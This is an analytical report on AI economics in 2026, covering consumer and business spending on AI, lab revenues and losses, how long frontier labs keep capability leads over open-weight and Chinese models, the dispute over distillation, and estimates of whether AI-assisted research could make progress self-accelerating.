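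Customers also pay more for some models for reasons benchmarks don't measure. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early study of OpenRouter, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60% on a coding benchmark when it answered without reasoning first. Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 73%, but developers used Claude more. Fradkin suggests Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, coding tools may have worked better with it, or people may have trusted the brand. A free version of Gemini with strict usage limits also complicates the comparison.

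Anthropic was being paid for a more capable model if the reason was hidden quality, but was capturing value its model did not create if the reason was habit or brand. Later evidence from Vercel makes pure habit less likely, at least for developers who can switch so easily. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a three-week suspension under export controls. Its daily use soon recovered to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it.

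Vercel's customers are probably quicker to switch models than most buyers, because they build software and have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. The Azure data that Demirer and colleagues studied include more established companies, which mostly relied on a single model.

### What households pay

The best evidence on consumers comes from payment card records. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses 114 billion transactions by 174 million Americans between January 2021 and April 2026 to track the same consumers' payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI over time. The main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to avoid counting people whose main card was missing from the data. Market Business News reports that this left 82 million consumers.

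In April 2026, 2.9% of the households paid for at least one of the four companies' AI services. 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all subscribers had a basic plan costing $30 a month or less, so very few households paid for the most expensive access to the best models.

Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the provider, were still paying after a year, so providers lost about 6% to 13% of their subscribers each month. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, compares this with business software companies, which typically keep 91% of their revenue from existing customers. A gap is to be expected because those companies sell to firms under contract, though perhaps not one this large.

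CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, which uses data from PNC Bank, is more favourable. It describes subscriptions as "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. But if subscribers left at a constant rate, that average would mean only about 16% remained after a year. The true figure must be higher, because many of the subscriptions in PNC's data were recent and hadn't ended yet. The two sets of data are compatible, and both show a lot of turnover.

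Egan and colleagues also asked why some people pay for two services. Someone might subscribe to both ChatGPT and Claude because each makes the other more useful, in which case the companies barely compete. Or they might value AI highly and be willing to drop either service if its price rose. The economists separated these explanations with a statistical model of demand, based on how each person's subscriptions changed over time. They found that people differ a lot in how much they value AI but much less in which company they prefer. Consumers have also come to treat the services as closer substitutes as the models have improved. Fewer people now pay for more than one, and switching increases around major releases.

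Demand is very sensitive to price. Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10% price rise would reduce demand by 46%, according to UA.News' *Робоча стаття Гарварду*, a Ukrainian report on the study. If this applies to one company raising its price alone, a standard formula gives the profit-maximising margin as 1/4.6, or 22% of the price. On a $20 subscription, the company would have a little over $4 left after the cost of serving the customer to cover all its research and training.

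The study concludes that consumers will probably capture most of the value. But consumers also respond strongly to quality, so a company could charge much more if its rivals couldn't match the quality of its model. The study cannot show how much more, because no company had such a lead when the data were collected. It also excludes free users and business accounts, and a cancelled payment doesn't show whether the customer switched to a competitor, moved to a free plan or stopped using AI.

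Most of the value that consumers get from AI does not become revenue for AI companies. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, asked representative samples of American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions made up about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, and Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI expects $35 billion in revenue for the year. That would put its worldwide consumer revenue at around $21 billion, about an eighth of the estimated benefit to US consumers alone.

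The $172 billion probably overstates what people would pay, since they tend to ask for more to give something up than they would spend to get it. A small number of enthusiasts also account for much of the total. The median user asked for only $11.40 a month, less than the usual price of a subscription, which may be why so few people subscribe.

### Anthropic's revenue and its losses

Anthropic's growth looks surprising given households' reluctance to pay. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing. That was more than its revenue for the first half of the year, even though it was selling some of the most expensive models on the market during a price war.

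Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Freedom Bunker reports that customers who pay by the token provided about 80% of it in the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion of $16.3 billion. The share of firms on Ramp's platform that paid Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8% in the year to October. That share grew less than threefold, compared with a twelvefold increase in revenue, so existing customers were probably also spending much more.

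This is strong evidence that many businesses will pay for a more capable model. Customers who pay by the token can cut their spending on any day, so they presumably think the work is worth at least what they pay for it. Their freedom to cut spending also makes the revenue less secure than income from long contracts. Spending on Anthropic's tokens through Ramp's platform fell 13% in September, although Ramp's customers are only part of the market and Anthropic had just lowered its prices.

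Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of its revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Customers paid the company a large amount, but it spent slightly more than that on suppliers and staff. OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter was much larger, at about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay.

A loss at this stage doesn't prove that selling frontier models is a bad business, because both companies are spending heavily on models they haven't sold yet. The accounts also don't show how much each existing model earned over its life, net of its training cost. A model that sells at a premium for six months might repay its training cost several times over, while one that a rival matches after six weeks might never repay it.

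## How long a capability lead lasts

A lab can charge extra for its best model only until a rival matches it. In 2026, open-weight models usually matched the best closed models four to six months later on public tests, and eight to ten months later on tests whose questions developers can't see. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also show roughly how far China trails the United States.

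### Measuring the lag

To measure a capability lag, take a follower's new model and find the earliest date on which a leading model scored at least as well. If the follower releases its model on date D and the leader first reached that score on date T, then

lag = D − T

The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is GLM-5.2's lag. Anthropic's Fable 5 already scored 60, but that doesn't affect the lag, which measures how long ago a model first reached the follower's level. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level is a much less certain forecast.

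A follower's lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then drops suddenly. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind on the same index in December 2024. Twenty-five days later, DeepSeek released R1, which on several tests matched a model that OpenAI had released 4.3 months earlier.

Epoch AI smooths out these jumps by averaging daily measurements of the lag. In October 2025, it put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, or about 7 ECI points. Its update for January to May 2026 put the lag at four months, or 8 points. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the first average covers almost three years and the second only five months.

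The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI refits the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. The gap in points doesn't depend on this rule, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six months is therefore probably a better summary of the lag than four.

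Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* estimates the gap between countries separately. The 7 months is an average since 2023. Chinese models were further behind than open-weight models in general until mid-2024, when Meta's Llama models were the leading open-weight models. Since then the two gaps have been almost the same.

Government institutes disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and said the gap was growing, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

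Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of model. On the ECI, DeepSeek V4 Pro was also more than eight months behind, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five months behind. The choice of test matters at least as much. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind.

Comparing benchmark scores directly can be even more misleading. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence report in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. That 3% gap can't be converted into months without knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. Scores also bunch together near the top of any test, because the strongest models have few questions left to improve on.

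### Public and private tests

An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. It measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a score threshold to when an open model crossed the same one. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart, which gave about 110 intervals.

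The most likely reason is that developers can practise for a public test. The answers may end up in a model's training data, and even a lab that filters them out can build training tasks that closely resemble the test. Closed labs can do this too, but they have more paying customers and can learn what to improve from those customers' everyday problems. A smaller lab has more to gain from a good benchmark score. If this is right, the lag on real work could be even longer than the lag on private tests.

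However, the private figure might be too high for other reasons. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes introduce small faults. Some of the private tests were only partly private, and the closed labs had some access to two important ones. All three tests of abstract reasoning were also private, so the longer lag could partly reflect the Chinese models' weakness in reasoning.

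The same analysis found that the lag was shortest around DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag has shrunk since DeepSeek V3. So whether the lag has grown or shrunk over the past two years depends partly on which of these two models the comparison starts from, even though they were released less than four weeks apart.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) included among its evidence the model's win over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

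Other assessments were much less favourable. The table combines Epoch AI's scores with results from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (by the blogger scaling01, 2026) and *On Kimi K3* (Mowshowitz).

| Measure | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|
| Four agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | Ahead of Fable 5 |
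| Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | About 1.5 months behind |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | 4.4 months behind |
| Overall judgement (Mowshowitz) | At least 4 months behind, probably 6 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (scaling01) | More than 7 months behind |

Kimi K3 did best on the kinds of task that the more favourable measures emphasise. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks it had chosen itself; 24 tested vision or agent work and none tested advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best American models in cyber skills.

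The ECI result is quite uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The first American model to reach 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March. If Kimi K3's true score were at the bottom of the interval, it would match GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, and the lag would be about seven months. At the top of the interval, it would match GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, and the lag would be under three months. Even a carefully built index is too imprecise to separate a three-month lag from a seven-month one for a single new model.

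Experience with the models suggests a longer lag. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beat it in their own tests. They attribute their preference partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, so it doesn't only reflect the quality of the model.

The claim that China had erased the American lead looked wrong within two months. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 to Fable 5.2's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so not all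 of that gap is new.

### How followers catch up

Followers manage this with far less computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a lab could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

Rivals can catch up by copying published methods. Even from a vague announcement, they learn that something is possible and worth pursuing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. But a follower still has to find out which details matter and then run its own training, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving its models.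 MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't spare them most of the research.

Leading labs also read what followers publish. DeepSeek's papers helped American labs as well as Chinese ones, and a method that improves both sides' efficiency equally does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but the best-funded labs probably gain more people than they lose. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Employees can also steal secrets. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets for two Chinese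 companies.

Followers also benefit from waiting, because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and came within two ECI points of it less than six months later, though the GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative. Ordinary users benefit from the same trend. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a gaming computer matched the best models from a year or less before, according to its list of work on *Open-weight models*.

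More efficient training alone is unlikely to explain such short lags. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a quarter each year, and that the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. The follower then needs ln(10)/ln(4) years, or about 20 months, to reach the leader's current level, by the formula used earlier for Anthropic's 2028 scenarios. If it could also cut its compute needs fivefold by learning from the leader's models (distillation), the lag would fall to ln(2)/ln(4) years, or six months. The calculation is rough, partly because leaders use much of their compute to serve customers, but it shows how much distillation could shorten the lag.

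### Distillation and the dispute over it

NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical distillation project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it indefinitely.

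Epoch AI's newsletter tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on a difficult mathematics competition, while the models DeepSeek distilled from it scored 73% with 32 billion parameters and 29% with 1.5 billion. A student may also do well on the skills its examples cover and poorly elsewhere. To reason reliably across many kinds of problem, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, which distillation can't replace.

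The scale of Chinese companies' distillation of US models became clearer in 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

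The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Billions of tokens would be enough to matter, since about four billion can suffice to distil a model like DeepSeek-R1. But the number of tokens a company collected doesn't measure how much those tokens improved its models.

China had already responded to similar accusations in April, when its embassy in Washington called a White House claim of industrial-scale distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were more conciliatory at talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though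 OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its explanation, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the Chinese one credits Chinese engineers.

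Kimi K3 illustrates how hard the question is to settle. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable 5 but published no proof. According to ignacyr's blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. Export controls also kept Fable 5 off the market for three of those five weeks, which strengthens Moonshot's defence. But this defence applies only to Fable 5, and Moonshot could have spent much longer collecting answers from earlier versions of Claude.

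Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much could be left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### What slows followers down

A leading developer can make its models harder to distil by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models might not keep up as such defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with hidden reasoning.

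Chinese labs also found it harder to get compute in late 2026. The US government tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai reportedly delayed new models as a result. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to about nine months, from between three and six. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether the chip shortage or the new defences caused the increase, because both came at about the same time.

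These obstacles matter less in some fields. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that he expects open models to stay close behind in coding, where developers can train on huge amounts of public code and check the results automatically.

A lab that doesn't release a model protects it completely from distillation, but also hides part of its lead. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, but only selected partners could use it. The public could first use a comparable Anthropic model on 9 June, when Fable 5 came out. Public comparisons were therefore more than three months behind Anthropic's progress.

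Followers have unreleased models too, so only the difference between the delays counts:

actual lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If a Chinese lab took one month to release a model after training it, a four-month lag between public releases would mean an actual lag of almost seven months. The public record may have understated the American lead even more in early 2023, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it.

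Scaling01 used the trend in Moonshot's ECI scores to forecast when the company would catch up with Mythos Preview. The central estimate was 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model. That gap is about twice Kimi K3's measured lag on the same index, mainly because the public comparison matches Kimi K3 with an older and weaker American model.

### The same lag can mean a larger gap

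A lag in months becomes a gap in capability only when it is multiplied by the leader's rate of progress:

gap in points = lag in years × points gained per year

When progress speeds up, a follower can stay exactly six months behind and still fall further behind in what its models can do. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now". Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the ECI frontier was rising by about 6 points a year, so a six-month lag meant a gap of 3 points. At the later rate of 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of 7 points. If progress doubled again to 28 points a year, the gap would be 14 points.

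A capability lead can have a large effect on difficult tasks. Under the ECI's formula, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Suppose a 7-point lead triples the odds on a benchmark where the follower succeeds half the time. The leader then succeeds 75% of the time. A 14-point lead multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the leader's success rate to 90%.

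A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first model of the reasoning era, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. They say the catch-up time halves with each era. If the frontier moved twice as fast in the later era, followers were still about as many points behind as before. The halving is also not fully regular, since open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, another early model of the agent era.

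Progress may already be faster than 14 points a year. Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, a rate of roughly 28 points a year. But three months is a very short period, and Epoch AI adjusts the scale as new results come in. From GPT-5.5 Pro in April to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was closer to 20 points a year.

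## Whether AI speeds up AI research enough for a lead to grow

If AI progress has sped up, one likely cause is that AI now does some of the research. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. The best available estimate is that AI's help is still too weak to keep progress accelerating on its own, but other reasonable assumptions would reverse that conclusion. Even if the acceleration did sustain itself, rivals wouldn't necessarily fall more months behind.

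### The feedback loop

Developers make models more capable by using more computing power and by finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so efficiency doubles when developers need half as much. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

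Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find still better algorithms. Working against this loop is the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. In their basic model, this happens when

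a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The first, a, is the effect of higher efficiency on the yearly gain in efficiency, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is well below 1 in most industries because ideas get harder to find. The second, b, is the effect of more capable AI on the yearly gain, and the third, c, is the effect of better algorithms on capability. The model multiplies b by c because better algorithms make AI more capable, which in turn raises the yearly gain.

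Suppose a is 0.4 and c is 1, staff and compute stay fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If b is 0.4, the sum is 0.8, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes two years. If b is 0.8, the sum is 1.2, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the eleventh takes about six weeks.

AI is still very useful in the slower case. Without it, the sum would be only 0.4 and the eleventh doubling would take 32 years. In reality, staff and compute also grow every year, so progress can speed up for a while even if the sum is below 1. Faster progress therefore doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

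### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that they can estimate it from data. It becomes

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points, and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For a lead to grow, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

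To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (ln(4)/16). But the survey was about a different model, Mythos Preview, so the fourfold figure doesn't quite match the 16-point difference.

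The 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. This table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At sixfold growth, close to the rate Chan and colleagues use in their calculations, the threshold falls to the estimated 9%. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support for the higher growth rates. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train Claude. If so, they have probably underestimated how good its algorithms are.

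The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold is about 23% per ECI point.

The 9% is even less certain, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster staff don't produce proportionally more research if they have to wait for compute. If staff account for a third of research spending, making them four times as productive might raise total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per ECI point.

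However, 9% is an average over a period in which coding agents improved a lot, so recent gains may be worth more. By October, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But a doubling would meet the 15% threshold only if the new model was no more than about 4.5 ECI points better than Mythos 5. The public frontier rose by seven points between June and September, so the difference was probably larger, and even these claims don't clearly meet the threshold.

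### Fully automated research

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI did all the research. Better algorithms would then directly increase the number or quality of artificial researchers. Progress would accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, although the 90% range extends below 1 in two of them.

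If the averages of these estimates are right, each doubling of efficiency takes about 24% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Progress that would take a year at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

This calculation ignores shortages of compute and data. Its estimates of r also come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they may include gains that came from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Some algorithms help much more at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. A lab with a fixed number of chips might therefore discover excellent algorithms that it couldn't use well.

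Compute could also limit the experiments researchers can run. Nobody yet knows how reliably small tests predict what works in large models. If they are reliable, AI systems doing research could get much further with the same chips. But if a test has to grow in proportion to the model it is meant to improve, the limited evidence suggests that a fixed supply of chips would prevent the extreme acceleration.

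Data is less of a problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can try many answers and check them automatically. A model can also test whether a change to a training program makes training faster. In biology, checking an answer may mean waiting for a laboratory experiment.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some large models. Many models of self-improving AI have capability reaching infinity on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can't happen if each generation takes a fixed three months, however large the improvements become. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If one generation doubled capability, the next quadrupled it and the one after multiplied it by eight, the third model would be 64 times as capable as the original after nine months.

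### Acceleration in only some abilities

AI could also get much better at research on algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration sooner in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in work where success is harder to judge.

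Even if AI speeds up progress in algorithms, the speedup might be brief, because AI research has weak links too. If a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency can at most double until somebody improves the other. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

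Narrow progress could spread to other areas if it led to a more general discovery, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples. But a lab can't assume this will happen just because its models are improving quickly on coding tests.

### More money for compute

The condition so far assumes fixed compute and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) lets both grow as AI improves. Better models raise output or a company's revenue, and the money buys more chips and data for the next models.

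Chan and colleagues put the links between algorithms, data and the different uses of compute into a matrix. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1% increase in one input speeds up the growth of another. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above 1. Several loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if none could do so alone. The researchers report that, in this model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can overcome the bottlenecks from tasks that resist automation.

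Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a sum:

research loop + training compute and data loop + research compute loop > 1

Their figure of 9% per ECI point puts the research loop at about 0.56. If an extra ECI point also lets a lab spend 5% more on compute, larger training runs add 0.33 (0.05 × 6.5). If compute makes up half of research effort, larger experiments and more artificial researchers add another 0.16. The total is then 1.05, just enough for acceleration.

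The 5% is only an example, and the calculation assumes that a lab can buy more chips without driving up their price. Data centres also take much longer to build than software. Still, a research loop that is too weak on its own could be strong enough for a company whose revenue is growing quickly.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of a lab's progress. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people.

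Its main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate includes three internal models that finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate without the newest models was about 1.7. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

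METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it rarely contributes entirely on its own.

This is good evidence that progress has sped up, but weaker evidence of the cause. The index is skewed towards tasks that are easy to check, and METR says that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period. Progress at the frontier has also sped up by this much before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the frontier's growth rate to April 2024, and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Apparently, a new training method can nearly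 double the pace of progress even when AI does little of the research.

The result also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab can also get more research done by spending more on running AI agents. If progress slows when that spending stops growing, the acceleration was not self-sustaining.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no sign of a shortage or technical limit that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible limits several times during the study. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

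Mowshowitz notes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes AI will soon go from being a very useful assistant to a researcher that can work alone. OpenAI's records of what its agents can finish are a better guide to how close AI is to doing so.

### OpenAI's research agents

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often coding agents completed researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the type of work.

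| Type of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Researchers gave agents different tasks as the agents improved, so the figures may understate or overstate progress. A shift to harder tasks, for example, would hide some of the progress. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and that more research activity doesn't prove science is progressing faster.

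Agents at OpenAI do about eleven times as much work for each researcher as they used to, but progress has not sped up nearly as much. By October, the median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, up from half a day, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14.

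OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who would accept a team 40% smaller presumably thinks six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the 12-fold figure from Anthropic. The surveys covered different companies and models, but people may exaggerate less when they have to imagine losing colleagues.

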